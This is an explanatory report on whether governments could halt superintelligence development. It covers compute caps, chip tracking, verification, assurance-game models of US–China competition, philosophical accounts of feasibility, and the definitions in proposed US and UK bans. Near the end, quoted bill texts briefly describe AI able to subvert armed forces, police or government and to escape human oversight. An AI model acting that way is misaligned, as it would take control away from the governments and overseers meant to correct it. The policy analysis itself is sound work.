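# Could a government stop the development of superintelligence if it chose to?

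## The claim that states could stop superintelligence and lack only the will

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence much more capable than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. It does not yet exist, but several companies are openly trying to build it, and a number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban its development. Much of the debate is about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, but people also disagree about whether governments could stop it even if they wanted to.

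The clearest claim that states could stop superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs, track the chips needed for training, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. They believed in November 2025 that the plan would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI [artificial superintelligence] if implemented today", and added that the political will for it did not yet exist. They also warned that advances in AI's abilities, or in how developers build it, could weaken the plan. The conference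 version, published in July 2026, repeats these claims and the warning unchanged (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

Andrea Miotti (2026) made the same case to general readers in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, and considers a treaty "well within the reach of existing tools of statecraft". In Miotti's view, the world lacks widespread recognition of the threat and the political will to act on it.

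The claim is that a government could stop superintelligence if it became convinced that it should, whether or not it would be right. Governments' present reluctance is no evidence against this, because it does not show what they could do if they changed their minds. *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told a technology conference by phone that "The whole thing is a hoax." In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Andy Burnham to back a ban, and the government answered that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

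### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a long list of numbers, called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights start out more or less random, and training, rather than a programmer, determines their final values. In a training run, computers feed the model data, compare its output with the right answer, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model.

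Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but there is an enormous amount of it, so developers use AI chips, processors specialised for this kind of calculation. These chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book from MIRI, puts the H100's price at about $30,000 and its power use at about that of an average American home. It also reports that the largest data centres of 2025 held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much electricity as a small city. Training one of the most powerful models at such a site took months.

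Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% of full speed would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about 25 years. A thousand hidden chips are therefore too few for a secret frontier training run, at least with the methods this calculation assumes.

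Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. A company with hundreds of millions of users still needs data centres full of chips to serve them, but a single copy of the model needs only a few chips.

Advocates of a ban target training because of this difference. A training run is a large and expensive operation that a government can see and interrupt, but it produces a file that the developer can publish and a thief can copy. Scher and colleagues argue that once there is a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. The same applies to a model able to automate much of AI research, because it could speed up the search for methods that need fewer chips. They want the halt to come before either kind of model exists.

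Controls on training runs do not cover every route to more capable AI. Better algorithms let a developer get a more capable model from the same number of operations, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge early signs of a shift towards methods that get more capability from inference, beginning with OpenAI's o-series "reasoning" models. If that shift went far enough, a government could police every large training run and still miss important progress.

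### The argument step by step

With those terms in place, the case that Miotti and the MIRI researchers share comes down to three premises and two conclusions.

1. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months.
2. A handful of firms make those chips, and most of the chips that matter sit in a limited number of large sites.
3. States can find, inspect and close industrial operations of this kind.
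4. So states could prevent a training run that would produce superintelligence.
5. So what is missing is the decision to do it.

Most objections to step 1 are about how long it will stay true. The advocates accept that it will eventually stop being true. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and Miotti thinks the resources needed could become too small to monitor within a few years. A critic who thinks this has already happened, or will happen before any treaty could take effect, rejects step 1 outright.

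Step 2 is less disputed. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The remaining doubts are about chips already sold and the chance of a covert project, a secret programme that a state runs or protects in breach of a halt. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably did not exist at the time of writing but could appear as governments come to see superintelligence as a strategic prize.

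For step 3, the advocates point to the ordinary record of regulation. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, cites government control of uranium enrichment and many American rules on drugs, housing, nuclear power and even hairdressing. These examples show that states can hold back profitable activities, but most involve one state acting on its own territory, which is the easiest case.

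Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, disputes step 3 on different grounds in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion. He argues that a large data centre seen from orbit might be mining bitcoin, streaming films or processing a retailer's orders, so the building alone doesn't show that anyone is developing superintelligence. This is a good objection to a ban that relied on satellite pictures. It has less force against a ban that relied on inspectors examining the chips on site, since AI chips are a distinct product that streaming and retail do not need in such numbers. It is harder to tell whether a data centre full of AI chips is running an old model or developing a new one. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this "a challenge, but not an insurmountable one", which is a judgment about methods still under development.

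Step 4 assumes a way to identify dangerous runs, which the premises do not supply. Kaplan argues that no clear test separates a superintelligent system from existing ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not, so the only effective ban would stop all related research. MIRI comes close to agreeing. If Anyone Builds It says that because nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie, prevention "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", though MIRI would make exceptions for narrow uses such as medical AI. Kaplan takes this breadth as proof that the proposal is defective, while MIRI accepts it as a necessary drawback. The objection shows that a ban would have to be broad and expensive, but not that it would fail.

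Another objection is that knowledge spreads. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* describes AI as the product of a scattered system of money, fear and expertise that no single regulator commands. It cites June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it pointed out that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted the order. The episode supports both sides, because a government did get a leading company to withdraw its best products, but the ability that worried the government remained available elsewhere.

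Scher and colleagues, who designed the proposal, are themselves uncertain about step 4. They say the proposal might fail because of covert projects or countries outside the agreement, and that it is hard to predict how well verification and enforcement would work. Their considered view is that the system is "technically sufficient", but nobody has tried it.

Some people who sympathise with the aim raise a subtler challenge to step 5. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself, says that political will might change dramatically, and that governments have real leverage because AI development relies on computing power from one specific supply chain. But he thinks significant barriers would remain even with serious political will. If he is right, states lack more than the will, though will may still be the most important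 thing they lack.

The two halves of step 5 also affect each other. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* treats political feasibility and technical enforceability as separate topics, using opinion polls as evidence for the first and chip tracking for the second. But *AI pause the case for ASAP* notes that a major reason people do not support a pause is that they think it is impossible. Persuading a government that step 4 is true may therefore produce some of the will that step 5 calls for.

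### At home, everywhere, and for how long

People who argue about whether a government could stop superintelligence are often answering different questions. They might mean stopping work in one country or across the world, for six months or for thirty years.

Within a single country, the state already has laws, courts and police. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation at this level, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. The effect of a national halt depends very much on the country. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain first prohibit developing superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. Britain could probably do the first part, but most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so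 the British prohibition would matter chiefly as an example. An American halt would stop the current leaders, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up.

No institution has the authority over the world that a national government has over its territory, so only a group of states could prevent superintelligence globally. The MIRI proposal starts with the two that matter most, the United States and China. Even if both halted, enforcement would be needed elsewhere, since Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. Other states could respond to a holdout, a state that openly refuses to join and continues development, with measures ranging from trade restrictions and sanctions to military force. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accepts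 that military force may be necessary. A person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that Washington could close every large American training site within weeks and that no available coalition could do the same worldwide.

Even people who favour some kind of halt disagree about how long it should last, and whether it should be a temporary pause or a ban with no set end. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades if safety research takes that long. They say that about five years might reduce the risk substantially but may be too short. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence and, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports, pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist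 Gary Marcus could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting a number of years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country acting alone.

A halt can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than it lasts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) cites a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, holding back one large training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low, but even a considerably higher one would be far short of six weeks. A government that stopped only the largest runs could therefore gain very little time, even if it enforced its order perfectly.

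### Who holds which position

MIRI, Miotti and other advocates of a ban believe that states could enforce one if they acted soon, and should do so. *AI is not inevitable* goes beyond inspection and calls for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues chose to leave chips in place so that people could keep using existing models, even though this would let a state break out of the agreement more quickly.

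A second camp wants governments to slow development without stopping it. Its most prominent member is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Only the first reason bears on feasibility, and it concerns rivals abroad, not whether the American government could stop American companies. Lifland stands between this camp and the advocates of a ban. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China would not agree, he would resume development as slowly as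 the competition allowed.

Critics who call a ban unenforceable argue, as in the Australian Institute of International Affairs commentary, that governments should instead control the most dangerous uses of AI.

Others think governments could enforce a halt, or at least impose one, but that it would be unwise. The policy writer Anton Leicht opposes a pause and complains that "it's something a government could enact", a line that *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* quotes against him. A government could enact a halt that didn't work, so the remark concedes less than his critic supposes. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate, doubts that governments could ever establish a global pause that achieved its purpose. It adds that a successful pause would still do more harm than good, because the system needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

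## How to tell "cannot" from "will not"

Governments pass laws that achieve nothing, and they leave many things undone that they could easily do. Political philosophers study the difference between these cases as "feasibility," mostly in work from the past twenty years.

### What counts as feasible

In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) call an action feasible if the agent would have a reasonable probability of success on trying it. They argue that this differs from the action being merely possible or likely. No law of logic or nature stops a person without medical training from carrying out delicate brain surgery, but the operation is not feasible for that person, who would probably fail if they tried. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly spend Saturday morning in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game, but going is still feasible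 because he would probably succeed if he tried. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from a similar rough idea, that a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about, and ask what would justify believing that they could.

Southwood's *The feasibility issue* applies the definition to Australia's government. The government could process and resettle refugees onshore instead of offshore, because it would succeed if it tried, although it is strongly disposed not to try. It could not eradicate recreational drug use, however hard it tried. Australia does neither, so results alone don't reveal the difference. People who say that states lack only the will to ban superintelligence think a ban is like resettling the refugees, while people who call a ban unenforceable think it is like eradicating drug use.

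One problem with this definition is that some agents cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines the swimmer Michael Phelps with a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he could never make himself enter the water to save someone from drowning. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under this definition, which many people find hard to accept.

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, defends the definition against most cases of this kind. Estlund argues that people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. In Estlund's example, Selfish Bill dumps his rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he cannot bring himself to dispose of it properly. Nobody would accept this excuse, because only Bill's own motivation stands in his way. The excuse would be no better if every other human being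 made it too. Estlund leaves phobias, addictions and compulsions aside as possible exceptions.

The argument also applies to societies. Estlund holds that a society can meet a standard only if its members are able to do what it requires of each of them, so evidence that they can't bring themselves to do it is not by itself evidence that the society is unable. By this reasoning, legislators who can't bring themselves to vote for a ban because they fear losing their seats are still able to vote for it.

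Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, replies that "try and not give up" is ambiguous. Danny starts writing a book, finds it hard and drops it after a week. Claudia writes excellent prose and makes repeated sincere attempts over several years, but fails each time because of despair and lack of confidence. Danny may well be able to write a book, since he hardly tried. Wiens argues that Claudia is not able to, even though the only obstacle is her own motivation, because repeated failure in good faith counts as inability.

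Wiens then describes a country whose dictator would fall if 2% of the population joined a sustained protest, though nobody knows this. Maggie, who is typical of the most committed 2%, repeatedly resolves to tell her husband or closest friend that she opposes the regime, but each time she stays silent because she fears for her family. She also expects too few others to join. Since the people most likely to act are like Maggie, Wiens concludes that the society is unable to build a democracy. Estlund has answered by restating the original point that people who cannot bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it.

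Zofia Stemplowska takes a position between them in *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020). She finds Estlund's definition too permissive and would call an action feasible only if some incentive would make the agent likely to perform it successfully. Bill's case presumably meets this condition, since he would take his rubbish to the dump for a large enough reward.

Part of this dispute is about the purpose of feasibility claims. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) argues that people use them for several purposes, including assigning blame and making predictions, and that no single definition suits them all. "Governments lack only the will" can be an accusation, and then Estlund's definition fits, because an unwilling minister should not escape blame by citing unwillingness. It can also be a prediction that a halt would follow if campaigners changed enough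 minds, and then Wiens is right that the sources of unwillingness matter. Better information might end Maggie's silence, which depends partly on what she believes about other people, but no amount of information would make Bill less selfish.

### Whose will

Unlike a person, a state is many people acting under rules, so "the United States chose to stop" could describe several different events. A president can act through a department that already has the legal power, as the Commerce Department did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. A new law needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and the signatures of other governments.

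Whether an obstacle counts as "cannot" or "will not" depends on who is supposed to act. If a president wants a ban and Congress refuses, the refusal is as real an obstacle for the president as a shortage of inspectors, but for the United States as a whole it is a lack of will. Similarly, China's refusal would be an external obstacle for Washington but a lack of will for the two governments taken together. For humanity, almost every obstacle except the laws of nature is a matter of will, while for a single official very few are. Brennan and Southwood warn in a footnote about this shift in claims that begin with "we", where the speaker may have some particular "they" in mind. The claim that "we" could stop superintelligence has no definite meaning until somebody says which governments, and which bodies within them, would have to act.

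Southwood points out that even if every member of a group can do its part, the members may not be able to work together as the task requires. Some groups are not agents. Democracy might be feasible in Equatorial Guinea even if no person or organisation there could establish it, because it might come only through gradual change that nobody directs. A coalition that does not yet exist cannot try anything, so the definition has to be applied to the governments that would form it, with forming the coalition counted as part of their task.

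In an essay published in March 2026, Carlsmith also distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by many. An actor with a lead can "burn" it, slowing down to work on safety without falling behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts. An actor can also drop out of the race, but those who stay in continue to create the danger. A single cautious company or country can do either without anyone else's agreement. Collective restraint could do more, but it needs agreement or enforcement. Carlsmith describes a range from a halt that one country gains enough power to impose on the rest of the world to one that every country joins freely, with mixtures of reward and pressure in between.

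Carlsmith calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck", which is close to what advocates of a ban believe. But he also identifies an obstacle that would remain even if two governments both sincerely wanted restraint. Most plans for a halt let development resume once it is safe, which someone would have to verify. Within a country, a regulator can examine a company's evidence without passing its methods to competitors. An international body would employ people from rival states, and the American government would assume that anything it submitted would reach China. Leaked methods would also help illegal projects and so shorten the halt. Carlsmith thinks AI-assisted evaluation or more neutral evaluators might help, but nobody has yet built such an arrangement. A ban with no provision for restarting would avoid the problem, though he expects fewer governments would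 accept one.

### Will that has to last

Estlund's phrase "and not give up" asks little of someone carrying rubbish to a bin. It asks a great deal of a government that must keep a ban in force for thirty years, because most of the people who would have to keep trying are not yet in office. A thirty-year ban would pass through at least seven American presidential elections. If each election left a 90% chance that the ban survived, independently of the others, the chance of surviving all seven would be

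0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

If another government's support had to survive seven tests of its own at the same odds, the chance would fall to 0.9^14, or about 23%. For the American ban alone to have a 90% chance of lasting, it would need about a 98.5% chance at each election. These odds are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. In practice, a ban might become easier to keep as companies and voters adjusted to it, or harder as the rewards of breaking it grew. But maintaining the will to keep a ban for decades requires many choices. The government that makes the first one can't control the later ones, but it can influence them, for instance by making withdrawal slow or expensive.

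This raises the question of whether a government should begin something it will not finish. Estlund discusses a case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it if he accepts. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought not to accept. Others say that he should, since he is able to write it. Estlund takes no side, but observes that even if the professor ought not to accept, he still ought to accept and write. These two claims are compatible because a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do the first without the second.

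A government whose successor is sure to abandon its halt may be in the professor's position. Carlsmith warns that badly judged restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, give authoritarian states an advantage, or let progress build up and then reach an unprepared society all at once. But the comparison is limited, because half a book review is worthless to the journal, whereas Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint could help significantly, since the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous development for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful about decades. The same government might therefore be capable of a three-year pause but not a thirty-year ban.

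### When each state's will depends on the other's

People often describe the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If so, an agreement without enforcement would fail. Carlsmith argues that the competition may instead resemble a stag hunt, or assurance game. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have the stag, but will hunt it only if he expects the other to join him.

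The following payoffs to one state, A, have that structure. Its rival's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival stops, A does better by stopping too, because 3 is more than 2. If the rival races, A does better by racing, because 1 is more than 0. So there are two stable outcomes, both stopping and both racing, because neither state would gain by switching alone, though both states do better when both stop.

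A has to choose without knowing what the rival will do. Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that the rival stops. A's expected payoffs are

stopping: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

racing: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1

Stopping is better when 3p > p + 1, or when p is greater than one half. If A puts p at 40%, stopping is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so A races. If inspections persuade A that p is 60%, stopping is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so A stops. A's leaders want the same things in both cases. They raced in the first case because they lacked assurance, which a technical improvement in verification later supplied, but an observer would have said they lacked the will to stop.

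Verification can also limit the damage when trust turns out to be misplaced. Suppose each side has a probability q of catching a secret racer early enough to start racing again itself, so that both end up with 1. Stopping is then worth 3p + q(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 1 + p − pq. Stopping is better when

p > (1 − q) / 2

If there is no chance of detection, the threshold is one half, as before. If the chance is 50%, A needs to think it only 25% likely that the rival will stop.

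The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because A's leaders expect it to bring lasting military supremacy. Without detection, stopping is still worth 3p, but racing is now worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is better by exactly 1 whatever the value of p. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, so no amount of confidence in the rival would make A stop. Only a change in the payoffs could, and detection followed by a response would change them. Even if A were certain that the rival would stop, though, q would have to exceed one third for stopping to be the better choice.

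Which set of payoffs fits the real competition depends on what leaders want and how great they think the danger is. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of extinction and otherwise shapes the world order. If its competitor builds it first, the risk is 60% and the competitor otherwise shapes the order. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10% and the order lies somewhere between the two. Carlsmith does not put values on these orders, but for illustration, A might value extinction at 0, an order it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40 and a shared one at 70. A's expected payoff is then 50 if it races alone, 63 if both hold back and 16 if only the rival races. If both race and each is equally likely to win, A's expected payoff is 33. This is again an assurance game, and A should stop if it thinks the rival is more than about 57% likely to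 stop.

Either of two changes would remove A's reason to stop. If A valued a shared order at less than about 56, it would race even if its rival were certain to stop, because mutual restraint would be worth less to it than the 50 it could get by racing alone. And if A's leaders put the risk of extinction from racing alone at 20% instead of 50%, racing alone would be worth 80 to them, compared with 63 for mutual restraint. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that leaders who don't believe in the danger at all may race whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Better inspections would not make such leaders willing to stop, because they aren't racing out of distrust of the rival.

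Verification is also limited to what inspectors can check. Carlsmith worries that governments could count each other's chips and still be unable to tell whether the other side was secretly improving its algorithms. Each might want both sides to stop this research but continue its own because it expects the other to continue. The race would then continue in algorithms, even though the agreement had ended it in hardware. This would limit how long the agreement could last, and governments that foresaw the problem might break the agreement early or never sign it.

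### Two ways to get the question wrong

One objection to this approach is that "could if it chose" is trivially true, because a government could, in some sense, do anything physically possible, including seizing every computer on its territory. Lawford-Smith (2011) raises this problem for theories of feasibility in general, arguing that if "feasible" means only formally possible, almost every proposal in political philosophy counts as feasible, including anarchist and communist utopias.

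Asking whether a government would probably succeed if it tried removes most of the triviality. Australia's attempt to eradicate drugs fails this test, although no law of physics forbids success. But the test can become trivial again if "try" covers any amount of effort. A government that tried as hard as the Allies did in the Second World War would have capabilities that an ordinary regulator lacks. Carlsmith cites the MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who note that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million personnel and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. He thinks humanity should be capable of a comparable effort against superintelligence. He may be right, but a ban that needed such an effort would be a very different proposal from one that needed a few hundred inspectors. Anyone making a claim about capability should therefore state how much effort and time they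 assume.

Some philosophers would call a proposal infeasible if its drawbacks are excessive. Southwood objects that whether something can be done and whether its drawbacks are excessive are different questions, and that an option with severe drawbacks may still deserve consideration if the alternatives are worse. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence think a ban is such an option, so defining these options as infeasible would rule out their argument in advance. It is better to report the drawbacks separately.

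*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* also objects that any definition which assumes the agents try will miss the obstacles that stop them from trying. For example, a government may not try to halt development because it fears that a rival would exploit the halt. Classifying that fear as a matter of "will" does not show that it is easier to remove than a shortage of inspectors, and in some cases it may be much harder.

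The opposite mistake is to call superintelligence inevitable because no government yet intends to stop it. Estlund's standard example, which Carey quotes, is that you could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, although you almost certainly never will. To show that a ban is beyond governments' power, and not merely unlikely, a critic needs either a record of serious attempts that failed, like Claudia's unfinished books, or a reason to expect that such attempts would fail. No government has yet tried to halt frontier training in general, so there is no record of failure or success.

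Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also help make it so. Carlsmith observes that in a stag hunt, assuming that rivals will defect gives each side a reason to defect first. In the game above, if a government announced that its rival would never stop, the rival would have reason to lower its own estimate of p. Credible signs of willingness to stop would raise that estimate. Such signs would have much less effect in the version where racing alone is worth 4, so the argument that pessimism is self-fulfilling holds only if the competition is an assurance game.

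### Three questions for each step

The work of stopping superintelligence consists of several tasks, and a government might be capable of some of them and not others. Three questions help to separate the obstacles in each:

1. Would the measure work if the governments named tried it and kept trying for as long as it was needed?
2. What would it cost, in money, lost benefits, liberty and the risk of war?
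3. Whose consent does it need, at the start and each time the decision comes up again?

If the answer to the first question is no, the governments lack the capability, and more determination would help only if it produced better methods or more partners. If the measure would work but those in charge are deterred by what they would have to give up, they lack the will. The third question is about others whose agreement is needed, such as a legislature, an ally or a rival state. If they refuse, even a determined government cannot carry out the measure alone.

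The answers also depend on the government's aim. The order to Anthropic needed only one department's consent to take a single company's models out of service. Keeping the dangerous ability out of the world would have required every developer with a comparable system to cooperate, including some possibly outside American jurisdiction.

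## Choosing what to forbid

A law against superintelligence has to define what it forbids, even though nobody has built a superintelligence yet. It could use a compute rule, which limits how much computation a developer may use to train any model, or an ability rule, which forbids models that can do certain things, however they were made. By late 2026, campaigners and legislators had published detailed texts of both kinds. The two kinds of rule differ in how clear they are, how early they give warning, how much harmless work they restrict and how easily inspectors could check compliance.

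### Limits on computation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on limiting compute. It would forbid any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from the coalition's authorities, who would also monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

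Some arithmetic shows how the cap on chips and the limits on training fit together. Suppose that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second. Sixteen chips would then reach the upper limit in

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

The same calculation gives these times for other numbers of chips and other limits:

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
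|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

These times are low estimates, because an H100 comes near that speed only with low-precision numbers. At 40% of that speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Someone who stayed under the cap and hid from the inspectors would therefore need at least two years to break the upper limit. The lower limit is much easier to break. Sixteen chips, possibly in a small office, could pass it in a week and in a year would do about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the amount that the treaty forbids outright. A data centre with 100,000 chips could pass the upper limit in under three hours. It could complete sixty illegal runs between weekly inspections, so occasional visits would not be enough. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors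 ongoing physical access to the chips.

The upper limit is low by current standards. A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 300 times larger, and would take 100,000 chips about five weeks at the speed assumed here, or three months at 40% of that speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. Both are over the limit, though neither was the most capable model of its time. The treaty restricts only new training, so DeepSeek could keep offering R1 to the public but could not train a successor on the same scale.

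Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run it would take to produce a dangerous model. They also considered a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They would let the parties change the numbers later, and they expect models trained within the limit to become more capable as methods improve.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, would pause "advanced" AI. The bill's official summary defines this as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the MIRI treaty's limit (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. DeepSeek-R1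 and gpt-oss-120B fall below the bill's limit, so the pause would allow new models of their size, while the MIRI treaty would prohibit them. No experiment has established either limit as the point where danger begins, so the two reflect different judgments about how much risk to accept.

A big advantage of a compute rule is that developers and authorities can apply it before training starts. The developer knows how many chips it plans to use and for how long, so it can work out whether it needs permission, and the authorities can refuse. An inspector only has to establish how many chips ran and for how many hours, and doesn't need to understand the model. Outsiders have more trouble applying the rule, because developers publish so little about their training that Scher and colleagues could find confident compute estimates for only some well-known models.

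The drafters would still have to say which operations count toward the limit. A developer could split one large run into several smaller ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and claim that all of them were under the limit. The obvious remedy is to count all the operations used to train a model, including those used to train any earlier model it was built on. This requires careful drafting and good records, but it doesn't require a scientific discovery.

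A more serious weakness is that the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer can make a capable small model by distillation, which means training it on the answers of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the computation. The MIRI treaty would leave large existing models in service, so people could distill them, and a rule based only on the size of the new training run would not prevent this. A small model built for one purpose, such as designing viruses, could also be dangerous without being anything like a superintelligence.

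A limit set in FLOP could also stop harmless work. A model that forecasts the weather or predicts the shapes of proteins might need more than 10^24 FLOP without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. A legislature could exempt such models, but inspectors would have to check what a model was for as well as how large it was. Scher and colleagues leave open whether FLOP is the right measure to use.

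### Limits on ability

An ability rule is meant to forbid the danger itself. According to Stan, the American bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most domains. This is a much lower bar than the usual definition, which requires AI to be *much* better at essentially *all* intellectual tasks. The second covers any AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

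The sponsors' first version set an even lower threshold. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released a model called Astra the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, AI at roughly human level. If Brockman was right, the summary described a product already on sale. Three weeks later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as covering AI that "exceeds" human cognition.

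Even "exceeds" is open to dispute. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks and still lose to the best specialist in each of them. The result also depends on how the examiner divides human thought into domains. A model will do better if programming, mathematics and translation count as three domains and everything people do with physical objects counts as one than if the list includes thirty practical trades. A court would need to know which people the model must exceed, and at which tasks.

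The British bill identifies superintelligence by its threat to national security rather than by comparison with people. Miotti's group, ControlAI, drafted it, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it to Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost the same words from the bill as introduced.

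Under this definition, a system could be a superintelligence without being good at most intellectual tasks, if it were good enough at hacking and manipulation to make the police ineffective. The definition is based on the danger that worries the bill's supporters, which makes it less arbitrary than a count of domains, but it isn't much easier to apply. Criminals circumvent the police every day, so a lot depends on what counts as serious damage to national security. The definition would also be awkward in a treaty, because the bill would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban on systems defined by their danger to the United Kingdom, and other governments would presumably want the definition to cover their own armies and police.

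ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate 2026 proposal, covers AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". During a House of Lords question time in January 2026, one speaker said that the definition of superintelligence is still being debated (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*).

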